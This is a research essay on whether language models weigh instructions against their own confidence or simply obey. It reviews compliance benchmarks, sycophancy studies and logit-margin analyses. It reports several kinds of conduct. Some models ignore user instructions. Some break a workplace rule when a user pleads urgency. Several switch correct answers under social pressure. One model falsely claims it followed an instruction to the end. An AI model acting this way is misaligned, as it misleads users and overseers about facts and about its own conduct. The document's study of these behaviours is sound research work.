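# Whether language models deliberate or simply obey instructions: evidence from internal computation and from behaviour

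## What it would mean to weigh an instruction

Developers train the language models in public use to follow instructions written in ordinary language. Usually an instruction agrees with what the model would have done anyway, but sometimes the two conflict. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer to a multiple-choice question is A. A user adds the line "answer B" to the question, and the model answers B.

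At least two processes could have produced that reply. The model may have weighed its confidence in A against the instruction, in which case it might have answered A if it had been 99.9% sure. Or it may have followed the instruction to answer B regardless of its confidence. The reply alone doesn't show which happened. If confidence counts, the model has some check of its own against a mistaken or malicious instruction, though it may also carry on when a user tells it to stop. Otherwise, what it does depends entirely on whoever writes the instruction.

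Compliance means following an instruction, whatever the cause inside the model. The model's own answer is the one it gives to the same question when no instruction directs it to a different answer. In the example, the model complies, and its own answer is A.

### From prompt to output

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token position separately. Each part computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. By the end, whatever the model has extracted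 from "answer B" and whatever it has recalled about the question are both in a single vector at the last position of the prompt.

From that vector the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. Lower temperatures favour the leading token more strongly. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again. Greedy decoding's output doesn't show how far ahead the leading token was, because the rule picks that token whether its lead is small or large.

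Researchers in this area often use multiple-choice questions because the whole answer fits in one token. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) read the model's probabilities over the answer numbers immediately after the prefix "Answer:". Raw probabilities often overstate or understate how reliable a model is, so they divided the logits by a constant, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. They chose the constant using 1,000 separate questions, to bring the probabilities into line with the model's actual accuracy. When the resulting calibrated confidence in an answer is 90%, the answer is right about nine times in ten.

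In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. It can then pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. To add that ability, developers train the model further on many pairs of instructions and suitable responses, across tasks such as translation and arithmetic, and often adjust it again using human feedback, as Kumar explains in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026). Bühler, Exler and colleagues note in *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) that this kind of feedback pushes models toward compliance.

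Instruction training acts directly on a model's output. It favours a B after "answer B" regardless of how the network produced it. Several internal arrangements would receive the same reward, so we can infer little from this training about how a model resolves a conflict between the instruction and its own answer.

### The margin between two answers

A simple equation separates the possibilities. Let the logit margin m be the logit of the instructed answer minus the logit of the model's own answer, with the instruction in the prompt. Under greedy decoding the model complies when m is above zero (assuming no other token beats both). Under sampling at temperature 1, the odds of B against A are exp(m). Now write

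m = a − w·d

where d is the model's preference for its own answer without the instruction, that is, the logit of A minus the logit of B on the plain question. If A and B share all the probability at 90 to 10, d is about 2.2. The term a is the push of the instruction toward B. The coefficient w measures how much of the original preference still counts once the instruction is there. On the plain question there is no push and the preference counts in full, so a is 0 and w is 1.

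To estimate w, a researcher adds the same kind of instruction to many questions with different values of d, then measures how much m falls as d rises.

- **Weighing** is a process in which the model's confidence in its own answer counts against the instruction, so that compliance depends on both. It predicts a w above zero.
- In a **fixed response** the instruction settles the output and the model's confidence makes no difference. It predicts w = 0.
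- **Gating** is a process in which the instruction switches off or turns down the influence of the model's own answer. It predicts a w that shrinks when the instruction is present.

The compliance rate does not determine w. If a is large enough, a model complies on every question in a test even with w at 1, because no preference in the test set is strong enough to overcome the push. Perfect compliance is therefore weak evidence for a fixed response. Imperfect compliance does not show that w is above 0 either, because a model with w = 0 and a low value of a will sometimes answer A under sampling, and those refusals are unrelated to how sure it was.

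The categories also overlap. A w of 0.5 fits weighing, since confidence still counts, and it fits partial gating, since confidence counts for less than it did on the plain question. One way to distinguish them is to strengthen the instruction from "please answer B" to "you must answer B under all circumstances". If the model weighs a stronger push against the same preference, a rises and w stays the same. If the instruction works by weakening the preference, w falls. Complete gating, where w = 0, is one way to produce a fixed response. Outputs alone cannot distinguish it from a case where the model never worked out its own answer, so researchers have to look for A inside the network while the model is writing B.

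The equation is also only a first approximation, because it treats a as the same for every question, which is probably not exactly true. An instruction may have less effect when it favours an absurd answer than when it favours a plausible one, and absurd alternatives tend to appear on questions where d is large. Estimating w without allowing for this would then give a positive value that was really due to variation in a.

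### Confidence as an input, confidence as a counterweight

A model's confidence can affect how it handles an instruction in two ways, only one of which relates to resisting the instruction.

In one phase of their experiments, Kumaran and colleagues used instructions of the form "abstain if you are less than 70% sure", where abstaining means choosing not to answer. The model had to pick an answer, rate its confidence, and give the answer only if the rating was above a threshold, which they varied. Even a perfectly obedient model has to use its confidence to follow such an instruction. Experiments like this can show that a model has a usable confidence signal and can apply a rule to it. They don't show what happens when that signal conflicts with what the user wants.

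When a model whose own answer is A is told "Answer B", it doesn't need its confidence in A to carry out the instruction. If that confidence affects the output, it does so by working against the instruction. Only this kind of case sets deliberation against obedience. It is easily confused with cases where following the instruction requires the model to use its confidence, because plotting behaviour against confidence gives a similar slope in both.

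Bühler and colleagues built a counterweight test and ran it on twelve models. The model plays a game of up to 15 cycles and can "take" or "wait" in each. In one version, taking earns one marshmallow and waiting to the end earns two, and the user tells the model to take. In the other, taking at the start earns one marshmallow per cycle for all 15 cycles, while waiting to the end earns three, and the user tells the model to wait. The instruction always favours the action that earns less. Using both versions is sensible because one alone could not distinguish a model that follows the instruction from one that would have chosen the instructed action anyway.

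Seven of the twelve models mostly did as the user said in both versions, and their first explanation mentioned the instruction in 265 of 268 complying trials. This is as compatible with weighing as with a fixed response, provided *a* is large, because a model that weighed the payoff and sided with the user could act the same way and cite the same instruction. The benchmark's score counts only the final action, and Bühler and colleagues state that it cannot show why a model resists. Every trial also contains the instruction, so the test does not measure *d* and instead assumes that each model would otherwise choose the larger payoff.

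The game contains a graded conflict that could help test for weighing. In the version where the user says to wait, taking is worth 15 marshmallows in the first cycle and 4 in the twelfth, against 3 for waiting. A model that weighs should resist the instruction less as this gap closes, and recording how strongly it favors one action over the other in every cycle might show this. Actions alone can mislead. In 4 of the 19 trials where GPT-5-mini eventually took against instructions, it first waited for one to five cycles, citing the instruction, then took, citing the payoff. This pattern may not reflect a change of mind. Bühler and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so if the two actions were close in probability, chance alone would produce a few waits followed by a take.

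Some instructions tell the model to consider reasons that would otherwise count against obeying. "Answer B unless you are certain it is wrong" asks the model to consider its own confidence, so a model that answers A because it is certain B is wrong is complying. A model can also be following instructions that the user doesn't see. Bühler and colleagues point out that developers' guidelines may require a model to resist certain user instructions. A model that seems to be standing by its own judgement against the user may therefore be following its developer.

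### How much a dependence on confidence proves

The weakest claim about weighing is that the surer a model is of A, the less often it answers B on request. This pattern would be enough to rule out a strictly fixed response, but the model's architecture makes it easy to produce.

The final residual stream is the sum of what all the layers have added, and the logits are a linear function of that sum, apart from a rescaling step. The margin between B and A is therefore also a sum, with one term for each component of the network. Some components might respond to the instruction and push toward B by a, while others retrieve the relevant fact and push toward A by d. If neither group affects the other, the margin is a − d. This gives w = 1, the full weight, even though no part of the network has compared the instruction with the fact.

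Some dependence on confidence is therefore the default, and its absence needs explaining. For w to be zero, something must keep the recalled fact from reaching the output or cancel it once it arrives. Real networks are more complicated, because later layers use the output of earlier ones and the two groups of components are rarely independent. Still, a positive w on its own is not good evidence of deliberation.

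A stronger claim is that an internal confidence signal causes the variation. Confidence is correlated with other things, such as how familiar the topic is or how the question is worded, and any of these could be driving compliance instead. Settling this requires looking inside the model, and researchers have four main tools for doing so. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes. Ablation removes a component or direction from the computation to see what changes. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to see which ones carry an effect. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to push behaviour in one direction. Kumaran and colleagues, for instance, made their steering vector by averaging the residual stream over 25 high-confidence trials and subtracting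 the average over 25 low-confidence ones. A probe can show that information is present. The other three tools change the computation, so they provide evidence about causes, though each has weaknesses.

If raising the confidence signal on a question, without changing the prompt, made the model less likely to answer B on request, that would support the causal claim. But a vector that just adds to the logit of A would also pass this test, and it would be a signal for an answer rather than for confidence. A convincing signal has to work in the same way whether the model's own answer is A, C or D.

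The strongest claim is that the model compares this signal with the instruction, that it does so across different tasks, and that the outcome responds to reasons. Joseph Raz, in *Reason & Reasons* (2007), describes Reason as a general capacity to recognise and respond to reasons, unlike hunger or the instinctive avoidance of fire, which are specific to some kinds of reasons. If a model's confidence restrained it only in trivia quizzes, that restraint would be closer to the instinctive avoidance of fire than to Reason.

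A model that responds to reasons should weigh an instruction differently depending on its purpose. Suppose one user writes, "answer B, I am collecting wrong answers for a quiz", and another writes, "answer B, I am about to take that dose". The model's confidence in A is irrelevant to the first request and highly relevant to the second, so w should be small in the quiz case and large in the medical case. The mark of deliberation would be that w changes when it should, in situations that the model's training did not cover one by one. It seems fair to require something of this kind before using the word.

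### When obeying is itself a reasoned policy

If w can rightly be small, then finding w = 0 does not prove that a model obeys mindlessly. Legal philosophers have worked for decades on the human version of this problem, which Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, describes as what could justify subjecting one's will to another's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) sets out Raz's account. First-order reasons are the ordinary reasons for or against an act, such as self-interest, desire or morality. Second-order reasons are reasons to act, or to refrain from acting, on first-order reasons. For Raz, a binding order supplies both, because it is a reason to do as it says and it also excludes some, but not all, competing reasons from deliberation. He calls such orders pre-emptive because they replace the subject's own view of the merits, whereas advice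 would be added to it.

Raz gives the example of a soldier called Jeremy, which Himma quotes in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (2024). Jeremy's commanding officer orders him to appropriate a tradesman's van, and a friend gives him strong reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits that the friend may have a case but thinks it does not matter, because orders are orders. In the notation of the margin, the friend is adding to d, but Jeremy's w is zero.

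Raz argues that an authority is normally justified when people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by working things out for themselves. The usual example is a doctor, since a patient who second-guesses every prescription gets no benefit from the doctor's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry distinguishes this from blind deference, because the patient stays alert to whether the doctor is trustworthy and acting in good faith, and may defer on some matters but not others. The patient still judges whether the doctor's word should settle which pill to take, but no longer judges the choice of pill.

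A model could show the same structure. Its w might be zero for an ordinary request from a user who is entitled to decide, but well above zero when the instruction comes from a pasted web page or when the user has clearly misread the question. If w stayed at zero in all these situations, it would be much harder to describe the model as following a policy of deference. A useful experiment would therefore vary the source's authority as well as the model's confidence.

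Not everyone accepts that orders work by exclusion. Himma argues that Jeremy could reach the same decision by treating the order as a very heavy first-order reason, one that only something like gross injustice could outweigh. He adds that even American military law does not demand obedience to every order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mian also thinks that exclusionary reasons are simply reasons that outweigh their competitors, Perry thinks they change the weight of the other reasons, and Shapiro holds that directives causally constrain a person's capacity not to conform. These views fit the equation fairly well, though they were not meant as theories of neural networks. Himma's and Mian's views correspond to a large a with w above zero, Perry's to a shrinking w, and Shapiro's to w = 0. The views are hard to tell apart in people, because the soldier takes the van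 under all of them. With a model, a researcher can vary d over thousands of questions and then examine the network's internal computation.

The comparison has limits. Raz's thesis concerns which reasons a person ought to act on, and Himma notes that it does not describe how people ordinarily decide. A patient who defers to a doctor can also usually say why, and can stop. When a model defers, its developers may have done the reasoning, having decided that deferential models serve users better and trained for it. Such training could instil the habit with or without some sensitivity to the conditions that justify it.

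## How often models comply, and what changes it

### A game in which obeying always costs something

The marshmallow game of Bühler and colleagues gives a first count of how often models obey at their own expense. In April 2026 they ran each version of the game 20 times on each of twelve models and recorded two rates. The active rate c_A is the share of trials in which a model took the marshmallow after the user said to take it. The passive rate c_P is the share in which it waited to the end after the user said to wait. In their terms a high c_A makes a model exploitable, because a user can talk it into a worse deal, and a high c_P makes it stoppable. The compliance index is the mean of the two:

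κ = (c_A + c_P) / 2

Scores run from 0, for a model that always chooses the larger payoff, to 1, for a model that always follows the instruction. The twelve models scored from 0.025 to 1. The seven that mostly complied in both versions and nearly always cited the instruction as their reason scored near the top.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest score. It never took when the user said to take, but it took in 19 of 20 trials when the user said to wait. In 11 of those 19, it called the instruction a test or a manipulation. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited in every trial, whether the user said to take or to wait. Both have a κ of 0.5. A model that obeyed only the instruction to take would also score 0.5, so Bühler and colleagues plot the two rates separately. They describe these two Claude models as the only ones that a user can stop but not exploit. They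 also read the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 as a sign that developers choose how compliant a model is.

Opus 4.7 may simply wait whatever it is told. That would produce the same 40 results, and the benchmark has no run without an instruction that could rule it out. If Opus 4.7 is responding to the user, simple weighing does not easily explain its behaviour. By obeying, it loses one marshmallow in the first version and twelve in the second (3 instead of 15). A model that weighed a constant push to obey against the size of the loss should obey more readily when the loss is smaller, but Opus 4.7 does the reverse. For weighing to explain this, an instruction to hold back would need a much stronger push than an instruction to act, and Anthropic may well have trained for that difference.

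Individual scores also need care. If a model complies in all 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true compliance rate still extends down to 83%. The small model Qwen3-30B-A3B looked unstoppable only because, in 13 trials, it waited through 14 cycles and then took in the last one, while saying it had followed the instruction to the end. It had apparently lost track of when the session finished. The index doesn't show why a model resists or, in this case, whether it resisted or made a mistake.

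The game also covers only one kind of instruction. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) put ten small models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, through five turns of increasing pressure to change a stated opinion, from polite disagreement to a challenge to the model's competence. The share of opinions that flipped ranged from 0% to 100% across models. On formatting instructions, the models in a pilot all scored between 0.87 and 0.95. Across the nine instruction-trained models, the two kinds of compliance had a correlation of 0.002. Nine is a very small sample, and formatting scores this close together would correlate weakly with almost anything. Still, it would be unwise to infer that a model will give up an opinion under pressure because it follows formatting instructions well.

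### Well-known facts resist more

If models weigh instructions against their confidence in their own answers, they should comply less often when that confidence is higher. Most behavioural evidence on this comes from a related problem, in which a document contradicts what the model learned in training.

Early results seemed to conflict. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages arguing for a wrong answer, and models adopted it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the quality of the false evidence, since a passage with one name swapped often still fits the original person better. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's own experiments did not vary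 the quality of the evidence.

The test varied how well known the facts were. It used 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something, divided into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights are private, and Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, whose weights anyone can download. Each model first answered the plain question, then saw it again after a sentence that asserted a wrong answer of the right type, such as another director's name.

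When that sentence came alone, nearly all the models followed it. Claude did so 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 97.6%. Compliance depended little on how well known the fact was, except in Llama. In a second setup, the conversation already contained the model's first answer, as its own earlier turn, before the user said that a new source disagreed. Compliance rates fell in this setup, and for four of the models they fell much further on well-known facts.

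| Model | Obscure facts | Middle group | Well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |

Jeripity Venkata also fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of following the document change with the logarithm of page views. The coefficient β was between −0.38 and −0.50 for the five models, so each one-unit increase in log page views multiplied the odds by between about 0.68 and 0.61. Gemini had the most negative coefficient, but its uncertainty is large, and its effect is no longer statistically significant when hedged answers count as a third outcome. It seems safer to say that four models showed the effect and Gemini may have.

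Page views are an imperfect stand-in for the model's confidence, because a famous subject may also make the false claim easier to spot. A program drew the wrong answers at random, and some were absurd: one named an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and another gave *Breaking Bad* a director who had died decades before the series was made. An absurd claim pushes the model less strongly toward the wrong answer, so the model may resist it partly or entirely for that reason, rather than because it is more confident in its own answer. Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence, a mixture of absurd claims and facts Llama had learned well. The effect of fame on Llama shrank by about half but stayed significant.

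Changing the instruction had a much larger effect than any of these manipulations. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata kept the false sentence and changed only the instruction. When told to answer only from the document and ignore prior knowledge, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6%, Gemini in 11.8%, Llama in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%.

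The "only the document" instruction is the closest test here to a user saying "answer B", but compliance was at the ceiling, so the result could not show any effect of confidence. Under the "own knowledge" instruction, the models again followed the false sentence less often when the fact was better known. Llama followed it on 55.9% of obscure facts and 27.3% of well-known ones. Claude followed it on only four of 34 questions about the most obscure facts, one of 33 in the middle group, and none about the best-known facts. But this instruction asks the model to rely on what it knows, so knowing the fact helps it comply with the user rather than giving it a reason to resist.

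### Advice against a measured confidence

An earlier study by the lead researcher of the 2026 abstention experiments uses the model's own probabilities instead of page views. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and computed a calibrated confidence from the logits of the two options. They then gave the model advice from an invented second language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. Because they had invented the adviser, they could make it agree or disagree with the model's first answer. The model could see that first answer in half the conditions, and a pair of x's replaced it in the other half. The prompt said that the model could change its answer if it wanted, so the experiment tests how models respond to advice, not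 orders.

With its first answer hidden, the main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, switched answers 85.0% of the time when the adviser disagreed. Its confidence in its first answer strongly affected whether it switched. In a follow-up with 10,000 questions per condition, the confidence at which it switched half the time was 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for 60% and 0.96 for 70%.

These thresholds are too high for a model that takes the stated accuracy at face value. With two options, it should switch only when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is, so the thresholds should be 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which the prompt said was chance, Gemma changed its mind more often than not whenever its confidence was below 77%. The model responds to contradiction more strongly than the evidence justifies. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that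 training on human feedback may be a cause, though they did not compare models with and without it.

The model tips when the margin m = a − w·d is zero, which happens at d = a/w, so each threshold gives the ratio a/w. Better advice raises that ratio. The separate values of a and w cannot be worked out from the thresholds, because halving both the push a and the weight w would leave each threshold unchanged.

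Kumaran and colleagues call the fall in switching cliff-like and contrast it with a gradual effect. It is tempting to picture a device inside the model that checks confidence against a cut-off, but simple addition would produce a similar cliff. They had to divide Gemma's logits by 3.3 to calibrate them, so its raw preference d is 3.3 × ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the calibrated confidence. At p = 0.77, d is about 4. Suppose that the advice adds a push of 4 and that w is 1:

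- At 67% confidence d is about 2.3, the margin is 1.7, and a model sampling at temperature 1 switches about 84% of the time.
- At 87% confidence d is about 6.3, the margin is −2.3, and it switches about 9% of the time.

The slopes that Kumaran and colleagues fitted imply a drop from roughly 80% to 20% over a stretch of the same width. This steep drop therefore supports a w above zero, at least for advice, but is little evidence about the mechanism behind it. Part of the slope may not come from the advice. When the model saw neither its own answer nor any advice, it still changed its answer more often on questions where it had been unsure, as one would expect from sampling alone.

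When Gemma could see its first answer, its switching rate under opposing advice dropped from 85.0% to 39.2%, although it had learned nothing new about the city. To check that it was not just copying the displayed answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong one as its earlier choice. Gemma abandoned that choice 74.5% of the time. In another variation, they told Gemma that the displayed answer came from a different language model, and seeing the answer no longer made it less likely to switch.

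This fits the table of well-known facts, where the model began to resist once its first answer was in the conversation as its own turn. In that study, GPT-5.5 stayed at 98.2% when the user only reported what it had said earlier. A model's preference for its own answer evidently depends on what the conversation contains as well as on what the model learned in training. Showing a model its own answer reduces switching more in some models than in others. GPT-4o switched 87.9% of the time with its answer hidden and 83.8% with it shown.

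### Wording, fines and managers

Facts and advice leave out much of the context of a workplace instruction, such as who issued it, how firmly, and what happens to people who ignore it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, varied these factors for a simulated purchasing assistant. An employee asks it which of five vendors should supply printer toner. The cheapest vendor charges $2,800 and delivers in two days. Only two vendors hold an environmental certificate, and the cheaper of those charges $5,200 and takes a week. The system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) includes a note about a state regulation on certified vendors. The assistant complies if it recommends either certified vendor.

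Without the note, the twelve models recommended a certified vendor in at most 8% of trials, so a model that complied with the note reversed the choice it would otherwise have made. With the note, average compliance over twelve combinations of wording and fine ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model.

Okamoto and colleagues repeated each condition about 25 times. The selection below gives the percentage of compliant trials for six of the models. The note mentions a fine only in the second column.

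| Model | "requires" | "requires", small fine | "encourages" | states that a regulation exists | same, manager permits exceptions | "not mandatory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 38 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 80 | 96 | 36 | 52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
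| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 43 | 19 | 29 | 7 |

A single cell has a 95% interval roughly 20 points wide, so small differences between cells aren't meaningful. But the regulation's wording made a large difference for Grok, which complied every time when the regulation "requires" or "expects" certified vendors, 8% of the time when it "recommends" them, and never when it "encourages" them.

GPT-OSS complied 100% of the time under every verb and every level of fine. With no fine, "recommends" lowered compliance to 84% for Qwen 3.5 and 88% for Llama 4, and "encourages" lowered it further for both. Okamoto and colleagues describe all three models as insensitive to the strength of the verb, but their figures fully support this only for GPT-OSS.

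Ignoring the verb may not be a virtue, because a regulation that encourages something does not oblige anyone to do it. Grok, whose persona includes saving money, may have complied 0% of the time because it correctly read the rule as optional. GPT-OSS treats encouragement as binding. It does not simply prefer certified vendors, because its compliance drops to zero when the note adds that the rule is not mandatory. With that wording kept, adding a small fine raises compliance to 74%, and a medium fine raises it to 100%. The size of the fine therefore matters once the note removes the obligation, but while the rule looks binding, neither the verb nor the fine visibly changes compliance. Raz's account of orders that exclude other reasons predicts something like this, but so does a strong first-order reason that keeps compliance at the ceiling until it is removed.

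Adding a small fine can make models comply less. When a $2,400 fine, with an audit described as unlikely but possible, was added to the word "requires", Gemini's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. It was 86% with a medium fine and 100% with a large one. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The effect is less general in the models than the paper's summary suggests. With the word "requires", GPT-OSS, Qwen, Grok and two others stayed at 100% despite the small fine. When the small fine was added to the vaguer statement that a regulation exists, Grok's compliance fell from 60% to 8% and Kimi K2.5's from 93% to 40%.

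If a fine were just one more reason to comply, adding it could never lower compliance. Mentioning a fine may change how the models treat the rule itself, as the daycare comparison implies. Or the models may have assumed a penalty worse than a rare $2,400 fine, so that the note lowered their estimate. The second explanation has some support from another result, in which Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92% when the user mentioned that a different office had just paid a fine for the same thing. Under both explanations, the models respond to consequences, so the rule alone doesn't determine what they do.

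Instructions from someone in authority overrode most of these effects. The fifth column shows compliance when a procurement director adds a note authorising any vendor and promising to deal with questions. Grok, Gemini and Gemma 4 then never complied, even with the large fine in force. Qwen, which had seemed one of the most reliable at following the rule, dropped from 100% to 0% with no fine but stayed at 96% with a large one. A board policy that put cost first reduced compliance even further for most models. These trials set one instruction against another, so they show whose instructions the models favour but don't settle how much the models' own judgement counts.

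Another comparison bears on whether models respond to reasons. GPT-OSS, at least, broke the rule more often when given a practical reason than when given a bare command. With the vaguer wording and a small fine, it broke the rule in only about a third of trials when an employee said that they knew the regulation and were overriding it. When the employee said instead that the order was urgent and that a week was too long to wait for the certified vendors, GPT-OSS followed the rule in just 9% of trials, and none of the other eleven models followed it more often. Training could explain this difference without any deliberation, since developers teach models to resist people who claim special authority and probably do much less to prepare them for people in a hurry. In some models, the effect of urgency persisted even under a standing order to obey the law whatever the user requests. With that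 order, Qwen's compliance with the rule under urgency rose to 100%, while GPT-OSS's reached 45% and DeepSeek V3.2's stayed at zero.

### What an average can hide

It is hard to estimate w when a model almost always complies. Suppose an instruction to answer B adds 10 logits in favour of B, and the model's own preference keeps its full weight, w = 1. On a question where the model prefers A to B by 99 to 1, d is 4.6, the margin is 5.4, and the model answers B 99.5% of the time. On a question where it has no preference, it answers B more than 99.99% of the time. Twenty or 25 trials are too few to detect that difference. A perfect score over 20 trials shows only that the margin is probably above 1.6, which is consistent with any w from 0 to 1.

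A graded result, in which compliance declines smoothly as confidence rises, seems more informative because we would expect it from a model that weighs the instruction against its own answer. But a model that never weighs anything can produce the same decline. For example, a model might always obey an instruction to say B when B is a plausible answer and never obey when B is absurd, however confident it is in A. If B is absurd more often on questions where the model is surer of A, its average compliance will still fall as its confidence in A rises.

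| Confidence in A | Questions where B is plausible | Questions where B is absurd | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 (always obeys) | 10 (never obeys) | 90% |
| 70% | 70 (always obeys) | 30 (never obeys) | 70% |
| 80% | 50 (always obeys) | 50 (never obeys) | 50% |
| 90% | 30 (always obeys) | 70 (never obeys) | 30% |
| 99% | 10 (always obeys) | 90 (never obeys) | 10% |

Compliance does not change with confidence within either group of questions. The last column still falls steadily, so a researcher who saw only that column would estimate a w well above zero.

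The study of well-known facts has this problem. Jeripity Venkata ran every model at temperature 0, which aims to give the same answer each time, and asked each question once in each arrangement. A rate such as 71% is therefore the share of questions on which the model followed the document, and it doesn't show how likely the model was to do so on any one question. Kumaran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but also asked each question only once per condition, so their curves are also averages, taken over cities.

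The purchasing study is less exposed to this problem because its 25 trials repeat one request with the vendors in a different order. Gemini complies 34% of the time, and the variation comes from sampling or from the order of the list. But this design covers only one decision, and the study doesn't measure how strongly each model preferred the cheap vendor.

Running each question 20 times would expose part of the mixture. At 80% confidence, the crude rule gives 20 obedient answers on half the questions and none on the rest, whereas a model equally likely to obey or not on every question would give about ten on each. Repetition is not enough, because a model that weighs the options will also answer the same way every time when it strongly favours one of them. Researchers also have to compare questions on which B is equally plausible and check whether confidence still affects the answer. Where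 a developer exposes the logits, a single run gives the probability of B directly, which is faster than estimating it by repeated sampling.

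## What the output probabilities reveal

Suppose that an instruction to answer B adds 6 to the logit of B. Without the instruction, the model prefers A by 3 logits on one question, 5 on another and 7 on a third. If that preference keeps its full weight when the instruction is added, B's lead over A, m, is +3, +1 and −1 logits. Counting only A and B, the probability of B is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), which gives 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27. Greedy decoding outputs B on the first two questions and A on the third.

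With greedy decoding, any positive margin produces 100% compliance, so only the logits distinguish a margin of +3 from one of +1. The logits also distinguish processes that produce identical answers. To show this, the table adds two models, one whose preference keeps half its weight under the instruction and one whose preference keeps none.

| Preference for A (d) | Full weight (w = 1) | Partial gating (w = 0.5) | Fixed response (w = 0) |
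|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3, answers B | +4.5, answers B | +6, answers B |
| 5 | +1, answers B | +3.5, answers B | +6, answers B |
| 7 | −1, answers A | +2.5, answers B | +6, answers B |

Partial gating and a fixed response both give B every time. But under partial gating the margin falls from 4.5 to 2.5 as the preference grows, while under a fixed response it stays at 6.

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) measured margins of this kind in 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt offered a true answer and a plausible false one, with a line of text endorsing the false one. They kept only questions on which the model preferred the truth without that line, so an answer flipped when the line shifted the margin toward the false answer by more than its original size. An endorsement from an expert flipped 55%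 of answers, and one from a user who claimed to be very sure flipped 47%.

Among models without instruction training, flip rates showed no clear relation to size. But under pressure, the larger model in a family had a higher margin for the true answer in 81% of paired comparisons. Most of those gains were on questions where the answer stayed the same, so flip rates alone would have been misleading.

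The study also shows why raw logits are hard to compare between models. Pressure moved the margins of instruction-trained models further than those of their base versions, by a median of 2.67 logits. But the instruction-trained models' margins were also 3.9 times as spread out to begin with. Once De Marez and colleagues divided each shift by the spread of that model's margins, they could no longer detect a reliable difference in sensitivity to pressure.

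In the equation m = a − w·d, the shift they measured is a + (1 − w)·d, which equals the push a only if w is 1. If the instruction also weakens the preference, the shift includes the lost part of the preference, (1 − w)·d, and so grows with d. Their analysis compares models with one another, so it doesn't give w for any of them.

### Measuring the margin

To measure m, a researcher ends the prompt where the answer should begin, runs the model once and subtracts the logit of A from the logit of B. Log-probabilities give the same difference, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction. Repeating the measurement without the instruction gives d.

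*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) scored every answer label directly in 19 models run locally, which avoids errors in reading free text. It defined sycophancy as a shift of probability toward the label the user favoured. The size of that shift depends on where the model started. A push of 2 logits raises the favoured label's probability from 27% to 73% if its margin starts at −1, but only from 0.2% to 1.8% if it starts at −6. A model that received the same push on both questions would therefore seem far more resistant on the one where it started out more confident.

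Answers longer than one token need a different score. *Layer of Truth* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and subtracts one total from the other. Each extra token lowers the total, so this score tends to favour shorter answers. The bias matters less when a study compares the same two answers with and without an instruction.

Models may also favour a letter or a position regardless of the question. To offset this, De Marez and colleagues placed the correct answer in each position and averaged the two margins. If small changes in phrasing shift d at random, a line fitted to m against d will be too flat, and w will look smaller than it is. This could be mistaken for gating. Averaging d over several phrasings would reduce the risk.

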